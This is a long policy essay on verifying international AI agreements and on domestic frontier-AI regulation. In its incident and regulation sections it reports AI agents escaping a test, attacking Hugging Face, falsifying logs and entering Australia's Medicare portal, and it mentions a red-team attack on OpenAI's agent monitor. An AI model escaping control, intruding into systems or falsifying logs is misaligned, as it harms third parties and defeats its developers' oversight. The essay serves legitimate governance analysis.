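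System cards often leave out what happens inside the company. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, a periodic document covering its models and safeguards together. The report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Even a foreign official who knew about the filters could not have discovered the gap from outside during those eleven months.

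Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and a government that punishes such candour will probably see less of it. The episode also suggests that a system card needs a follow-up. Six months after a release, a developer could report whether the safeguards had worked as described, which incidents had occurred, and whether it was using a stronger model internally. Foreign governments would also benefit if each card listed a contact who could tell them whether a suspicious agent belonged to the company.

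### What states could report about themselves

Governments publish much less about their own use of AI, especially in the armed forces, than they ask companies to publish. Many have national strategies, but these describe intentions. States have no established exchange of reports on military AI comparable to the annual declarations on laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. But states have reported arms transfers and exchanged data on troop movements, so military secrecy does not rule out every kind of report.

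Shoker and colleagues suggest building measures for AI into existing commitments, such as the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. Each state that has endorsed it could publish a page or two a year on how it has kept its promises:

- the written rule on which decisions a human must make, and who can make exceptions
- how many weapons with AI functions it reviewed for legality, and how many it rejected or changed
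- who has the authority to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly
- accidents in which AI played a part, described in enough detail for other armed forces to avoid the same mistake
- which civilian agencies use AI agents that act outside the agency's own network, and whom to contact about them

A foreign defence ministry would learn what commanders are supposed to do, and could compare this with what they do in exercises. It would not learn what the systems can do, where they are or whether officers follow the rule under pressure. It should also expect the reporting state to exaggerate how much control humans have and to omit accidents that expose a weakness. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly not take part.

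The rule, the first item on the list, is the easiest to start with. It contains no technical secrets, and a government that wants others to believe it keeps humans in control has an interest in publishing the rule. Accident reports would be more valuable but much harder to get. A state might begin by sharing a report on one old accident with an ally, then offer the same report to a rival.

### Signs that reporting is decaying

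**Late filings.** The OECD invites organizations to update their reports every year. Of the 25 that filed in 2025, nine had not filed again by 19 November 2026. Three of the nine, including Amazon, had first filed in October or November 2025, so they were at most five weeks late. The other six, including SoftBank, were about six months late or more. Some may have been waiting for the new questionnaire. More than 50 organizations had pledged in May to use it, but fewer than half of them had a report on the OECD's website by 19 November. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, was among those without one.

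Publication dates don't reliably show who reported late. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports on a single day, 2 October, including many for the second quarter. It should also publish the date it received each report.

The easiest way to find text copied from an earlier report is to compare this year's answers with last year's and mark what has changed. A description of a company's board may reasonably stay the same, but an account of testing should change if the company has released new models since. Heavy linking can hide the same problem, because a company can change a linked page without changing its report, or let that page go out of date. Readers of OpenAI's 2026 report should first check whether it explains how agents escaped from a test in July.

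**Missing countries.** The total number of reports can rise even as the most important participants drop out. The number of reports to the OECD grew by ten between 2025 and 2026, and the number from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire, rose from none to ten. If most of the French organizations stop reporting once another country holds the presidency, they probably took part more because of the occasion than because the reports were of lasting use to them.

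The gaps in American and Chinese participation matter more. American companies report to the OECD but Chinese companies do not, and the United States no longer nominates an expert to the International AI Safety Report, though China does. As a result, neither exchange gives the two governments comparable information about each other. They could ask each other for it in their own dialogue, starting with a short report from each on the same few questions.

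## Checking claims and responding to breaches

Even if the United States and China answered the same questions in the same format, each would still have to decide whether to trust the other's answers. No court can enforce a confidence-building measure on AI, and no foreign inspector has a right to enter an American or Chinese data centre. A government will therefore keep its promise only if it prefers to or expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. A simple calculation helps show when better information is enough and when a penalty is needed.

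### The incentive in numbers

Suppose two governments promise to hold back any AI model that fails an agreed safety test. Each can keep the promise (restrain) or secretly break it (race). One government's payoffs might look like this, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative, but there is a reason to rank unilateral restraint last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a state that restrains itself alone may fall behind without becoming much safer. Its rival's carelessly built system could still help terrorists or escape human control.

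If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint has an expected payoff of 4p, and racing has one of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is two-thirds or more. Both governments like joint restraint best, but one that thinks the other only 50 per cent likely to restrain will race, because the expected payoff is then 2.5 for racing and 2 for restraint. France's Defence Ethics Committee reasoned similarly in 2021. It advised continued research into autonomous weapons, partly because an enemy might develop them, as Shoker and colleagues note.

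Information can change this choice. Suppose the doubtful government receives a clean report on its rival from an outside evaluator. A restrained rival would get such a report 90 per cent of the time, and a racing rival, by hiding things, 30 per cent. The government should now put p at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Restraint now has an expected payoff of 3 and racing 2.75, so the government has reason to keep its promise even though none of the underlying payoffs has changed. By the same arithmetic, a government that starts out 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint needs evidence at least twice as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. If it starts at 20 per cent, the evidence must be at least eight times as likely. A declaration that any government would sign, honest or not, makes no difference in either case because both kinds of rival are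 equally likely to sign it.

Now let racing against a restrained rival pay 5 instead of 3. Racing then pays 2 + 3p on average, and restraint could match it only if p were 2, which is impossible. No level of trust suffices, since even a government certain of its rival's restraint gains 1 by cheating. Only an expected penalty, the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught, can close the gap. It has to reach 2 − p:

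| Chance that the rival restrains | Expected penalty needed | Detection chance needed if getting caught costs 2 | Detection chance needed if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 75% | 38% |

(The table assumes that a government that cheats faces the penalty even if its rival cheated too.) False accusations make the penalty a weaker deterrent. If honest governments have a 10 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake and those that cheat have a 50 per cent chance of being penalised, cheating adds only 40 percentage points to the risk. The penalty must then be 2.5 instead of 2 to deter a government that is certain its rival won't cheat.

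The payoffs depend on the promise. A government gains little by keeping quiet about an AI agent that has escaped into a foreign hospital's systems, so a promise to warn probably resembles the first case. A promise to stop training stronger models looks more like the second. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Two governments in that position may both think they would gain by secretly training stronger models.

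### What each source of evidence offers

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party check another's claims without relying on its word. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions, which are whether the declared computing work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rule, whether the owners can account for all the work done in known data centres, and whether there are hidden data centres. Checking a promise to do something, such as running a particular test, requires answering only the first question, while checking a promise that nobody will do something usually requires answering all four. Designers of a voluntary measure should therefore prefer promises to act and write them down precisely. Nobody can yet verify compliance with the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for instance, because the two governments have not agreed which decisions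 it covers.

| Source | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a party claims, in a form that later events can contradict | In use | Only what the party chooses |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a company's account matches its models and records | Just beginning, in the United States | Many to the evaluators, few to foreign governments |
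| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, but no international programme exists | Few, if the questions stay narrow |
| Intelligence | Undeclared projects and false statements | In use, with unknown success | The rival's, and the collector's own methods if it publishes |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | How much computing takes place, and eventually what kind | Satellites can find large sites; most devices are still research | Potentially models, data and code |
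| Inspections | Whether chips are where their owner says, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Long practised for nuclear sites and armies, not agreed for AI | Site layouts, and military work nearby |

Declarations are more useful when someone compares them with incidents found independently. Suppose victims and security researchers find 20 cross-border incidents in a year, and the responsible government had already reported 12 of them. That suggests it reports about 60 per cent of incidents. The true rate is probably lower, because outsiders tend to find the conspicuous incidents, which are also the hardest to hide.

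### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House accord, agreeing among other things to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

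Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team must also keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

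SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

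Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. OpenAI's experience shows how fragile voluntary access can be. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account of the dismissals is right, staff will tell evaluators less if they fear for their jobs.

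Still, evaluators have published findings critical of companies. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey whose small sample and vague questions provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR also reported that in October one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

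METR also ran a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A foreign government can use such a statement to judge roughly how much it is missing, but it has to trust METR, an American nonprofit that the companies invited in. Evaluators can also report only what their tests reveal, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside a test's specific settings.

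Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese developer, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese guidance does call for developers to validate safety during training, and it lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk. Beijing can read outside evaluators' findings about American companies, but Washington gets nothing comparable about Chinese ones. The two governments could narrow this gap by agreeing on five or six questions, such as whether anyone outside a company has tested its strongest internal model. A Chinese regulator and an American evaluator could each answer them for the companies they examine.

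### Employees and intelligence agencies

A secret AI programme needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini in the papers that introduced those models, and these lists leave out most of the staff who build and maintain data centres. A formal reporting programme could let employees read some of what their employer has declared, give them regular private meetings with the verifiers, and reward accurate reports. Verifiers could also interview staff on an agreed list of topics and compare their answers.

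Neither method needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore expect both to be critical if governments need verification soon. But a state can confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and an employee who tells a foreign government about a secret project risks being charged with espionage. As AI models take over more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a violation.

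Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A state with weak intelligence services could take some comfort in knowing that the United States and China watch each other. But governments have trouble convincing others of what their agencies find. Showing an intercepted message reveals that a government can intercept such messages, and if it withholds the message, others have to take its word.

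### Chips and data centres

Large models need thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to count than ideas or data. The aim of most monitoring research is to check what the chips are doing without revealing a company's models. One method that Baker and colleagues describe would work roughly like this:

1. The company keeps records of its computing work and gives the verifier a short code for each one, which would no longer match if someone altered the record.
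2. The verifier picks some records at random.
3. A small computing cluster that both sides guard repeats that work.
4. The cluster reports only whether the results match, so the model and the data stay inside.
5. Power meters give an estimate of all the work the data centre did. If it is well above the declared total, some work is missing from the records.

Random checks are efficient. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. A repeated calculation can give a slightly different answer for innocent reasons, such as rounding. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove these differences fairly easily, but are less confident about other steps. Nobody has a dependable way to detect data and code designed to fool the check, and power meters have a margin of error that could let a company hide some work.

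Other designs put the check inside the chip or on the cables between chips. Security features in chips could record their activity very precisely, but a verifier would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Devices on the cables could come from a source that both sides have vetted, although the best versions would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which would be less intrusive. Verifiers would still need other methods to decide from the resulting record whether the work had obeyed a rule. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all the technical methods until research has advanced considerably.

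None of these devices helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a site can be before it disappears among ordinary buildings:

| Size, in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling equipment |
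| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

The upper limit is based on a single study, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Spy agencies may do better, but these figures apply only if nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They also report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

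*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre hidden under water, a possibility that researchers had not seriously studied. The builders might reveal it sooner, because few companies know how to put a data centre under water, as Baker and colleagues note, and their employees could talk.

Unlike satellites, inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms, and install cameras that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA already does at nuclear sites. But they cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. States also fear what else inspectors might notice, so Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. The Soviet Union accepted inspections of its army exercises only after decades of refusal, and neither the United States nor China has offered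 to open its data centres to inspectors. A voluntary visit to one civilian site, with the route agreed beforehand, is probably the most that a confidence-building measure could achieve at present.

### Responding to a breach

A government that suspects a breach should usually begin with a private question. The other government may not know what one of its companies did, or the evidence may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms control research to support a standing commission of experts that would deal with such doubts promptly. But a commission cannot force an answer. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States considered it a violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences and raised the matter in the treaty's commission, then in public. The Soviet government said the radar was for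 tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

If the answer is unconvincing, the questioner can ask for more evidence about the suspect company or site, such as extra interviews or a larger sample of records. An honest government has a reason to agree because it wants to clear its name. The prospect of this extra work also gives companies an incentive to keep good records. A refusal doesn't prove a breach, but it should lower the questioner's estimate of p, because a restrained rival is less likely to refuse than a racing one.

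A public accusation has few drawbacks for the accuser if the evidence is not secret, as when a hospital has its own logs of an intrusion. It works less well when the case depends on secret intelligence, and it may lead the other government to defend a company it would otherwise have disciplined. The accuser should also say what it wants, such as a missing incident notice, so that the other side can end the dispute by supplying it.

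A government can easily suspend cooperation and later resume it. It could withhold test results, cancel a visit or stop sending routine reports. It should keep sending urgent warnings, because an agent loose in a foreign network also endangers the sender's interests. The American delegation struck a similar balance in 1980 when it went to Moscow but declined the hospitality. In terms of the payoff example, however, losing access to another government's reports is a small penalty. It might deter a government from withholding a warning, but it would hardly deter one that expected a decisive lead.

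Trade measures can hurt much more. Chhabra (2025), who had led the American side in Geneva and was by then at Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor in the AI race that the United States could control. But a penalty deters only to the extent that it would not have been imposed anyway. The United States keeps tightening its chip controls for competitive reasons, so a Chinese official who expects more controls whatever his government does has little reason to fear them as a punishment. To make the threat effective, the United States would have to promise not to impose a particular restriction as long as China complied. Linking chip controls to a safety agreement in this way may be worth the risk for a limit on AI development, but not for an incident channel.

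A rival could commit ten small, deniable breaches, each too doubtful to justify a serious response. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases. For instance, a government might suspend one exchange after the second unexplained incident and two after the fourth. The parties should agree on such steps in advance, because a response that seems arbitrary can itself look like a breach.

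### Objections to voluntary measures

Some critics in the United States believe Beijing will use talks to gather information and slow the United States while China catches up. In a 2026 essay on competition with China, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should above all avoid wasting their advantage. A reader who agrees could easily conclude that any restraint shared with a rival is a mistake. Chinese critics also distrust the talks, because of the chip controls.

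Defenders reply that a country can protect its lead and still exchange warnings. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both a longer American lead and research into verification for parties that distrust each other, on the grounds that a lead provides time and bargaining power. McGuire doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreements but still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. The objection is strong against an unverified promise to stop training, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal, but weak against a notice that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network, which gives a rival almost nothing it can use.

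Others worry that voluntary measures provide cover for racing, because a government can point to its dialogue and a company to its evaluators while both go as fast as before. The White House accord gives this worry some support, because the government presented it while signalling that it planned no regulation for now. CNBC quotes critics who compare such self-policing to relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The best reply is that some measures, unlike a joint photograph, reveal facts that embarrass the people who adopted them, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report did. A sceptic can reasonably ask what unwelcome facts any measure could reveal and who would be free to publish them.

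Many supporters of a treaty also fear that small promises will use up the political will for binding limits. Voluntary measures can grow into formal rules, as Shoker and colleagues argue, but they do not always do so. The European army measures led to compulsory inspections, whereas the declarations on biology never led to an inspectorate. The outcome seems to depend on whether governments later want more. A measure can at least avoid obstructing stricter terms if its text sets a date for the parties to consider them.

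### The case for a treaty with verification

Goodwill will not hold a limit in place if states gain more by cheating than by complying, so supporters of a treaty want binding rules, a good chance of detecting violations and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes one of the strictest versions. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. Inspectors would watch the chips in registered facilities, and owners would have to switch off any hardware whose use nobody could verify.

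The supply chain makes part of this feasible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. States could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards and, in the worst case, halt production. Existing chips are harder to track. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days (assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second). Two other proposals set their ban at 10²⁷, which would take the same cluster about eight years. A looser limit is much easier to verify, but it allows more dangerous models, and better algorithms will reduce the computing power they need.

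A strict treaty has further weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A body that could shut down data centres around the world would also hold a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

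Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign such a treaty soon. That could change after a disaster or a near miss, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, and verification methods would then have to work within months. This is the best argument for starting voluntary verification work now. The two governments could each set up a small cluster with harmless data, install the same monitoring devices and invite the other side's engineers to try to cheat. They would learn which devices fail before either had to rely on them. Starting to track new chips early would also help, because inspectors might later have to find every chip that left the factory without a record.

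## What domestic AI regulation requires and where it stops

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand OpenAI's records under state law, a power that a confidence-building measure gives no government. He subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026 over incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued it in November.

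Governments regulate AI domestically through two main kinds of law. Consumer-protection rules cover products that deceive or harm their users. Public-safety rules bind developers of advanced AI because their models could injure people who have never used them.

### Consumer-protection rules

The main American rule is a general ban on deceptive business practices, which has been in the Federal Trade Commission Act since 1938 and does not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied it to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. For example, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The states have similar laws, and at least eight are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated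 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Other uses, such as ranking job applicants, count as high-risk. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

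China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover products such as AI companions. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required providers to warn users against excessive use and to intervene if someone showed signs of addiction.

A foreign defence ministry has little reason to follow any of this, because nobody would mistake an addictive companion app for an attack.

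### Public-safety rules for developers

The AI Act also binds developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that their failures could do serious damage across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The developer must test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the model is released under an open licence, as the Arabic news site Arab48 points out.

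California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Their laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
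| **What they report** | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents | As in California |
| **To whom** | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general |
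| **Deadline for incidents** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes an anonymized summary each year | Probably similar to California's, which the law follows | The state's published summary must leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
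| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (as first signed) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **In force** | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

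The California column follows the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's law is less settled. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's but kept a 72-hour deadline. The New York penalties are the ones eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported at the first signing. The Department of Financial Services can still write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

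The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and the penalties from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The software distributor Carahsoft gives January 2027 as the starting date.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the act.

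The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's cap for a single violation. A company that size could treat the American penalties as a minor expense, though it would probably care more about the publicity.

Illinois goes further than the other two states in requiring audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture might not meet that requirement, because the two share a business group. California's SB 813, which takes effect in January, instead creates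 a voluntary framework for independent assessors, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That part of the law would not protect an engineer who told a foreign government that one of her company's AI agents had entered the government's networks.

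These laws blur the distinction that Shoker and colleagues drew in 2023 between rules governing companies' dealings with consumers and measures between states. California's legislators cited hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among their reasons for SB 53, and American and Chinese specialists discuss the same dangers in unofficial talks. A report to a Californian agency could therefore contain the information a foreign government most needs.

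China's filing and labelling rules are mainly about content. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Chinese officials can use the filings to see which services exist and who runs them, which would help them answer a question from abroad. But neither a filing nor a label would alert anyone to an escaped agent.

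### Incidents that the definitions miss

A short deadline is of little use if the event does not count as an incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning a single event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
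- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable by itself, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. An AI agent's entry into a government website such as Australia's Medicare portal is probably not reportable either, since nobody was hurt.

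The attack on Hugging Face is less clear-cut. As far as is known, it injured no one, so only the item on deception could apply. The agents falsified logs, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive the company. But OpenAI would also have had to decide that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers could have argued either way.

If the law had covered the attack, it would have changed little, because OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before either deadline would have passed. The company had traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so California's deadline would have been 4 August and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July.

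A 72-hour rule would have mattered more in the Medicare case. OpenAI discovered the access in August, so it would have had to report by 3 September at the latest, a week before it told Australia. But the rule would have helped Australia only if a state had defined unauthorized access as an incident and someone had then passed on the information.

California's 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them closely. Legislators could correct this by starting the 15 days when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered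 the incident.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has had the widest powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

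So far the Commission has sent formal requests for information. The first went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty others on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them.

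The safety questions cover security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding and mentions possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Sending a request does not mean the Commission has found that anyone broke the law. If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can test a model itself. In October it was still reviewing the replies.

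The Commission also has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Thousands of pages of test results from a single company could keep a team of that size busy for months.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the most important test in the United States. It concerns the Hugging Face attack, but its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be one reason. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues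 OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added. The court will have to decide whether California can use a law on unfair business practices against a company whose model attacked another company before the model was on sale. If the court allows this, consumer-protection law will extend well into matters covered by the public-safety rules.

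The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and Congress could still change the state rules. No federal statute currently overrides them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), although a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would originally have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves her version's chances, but she has not yet released the full text.

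### Models and users outside the law

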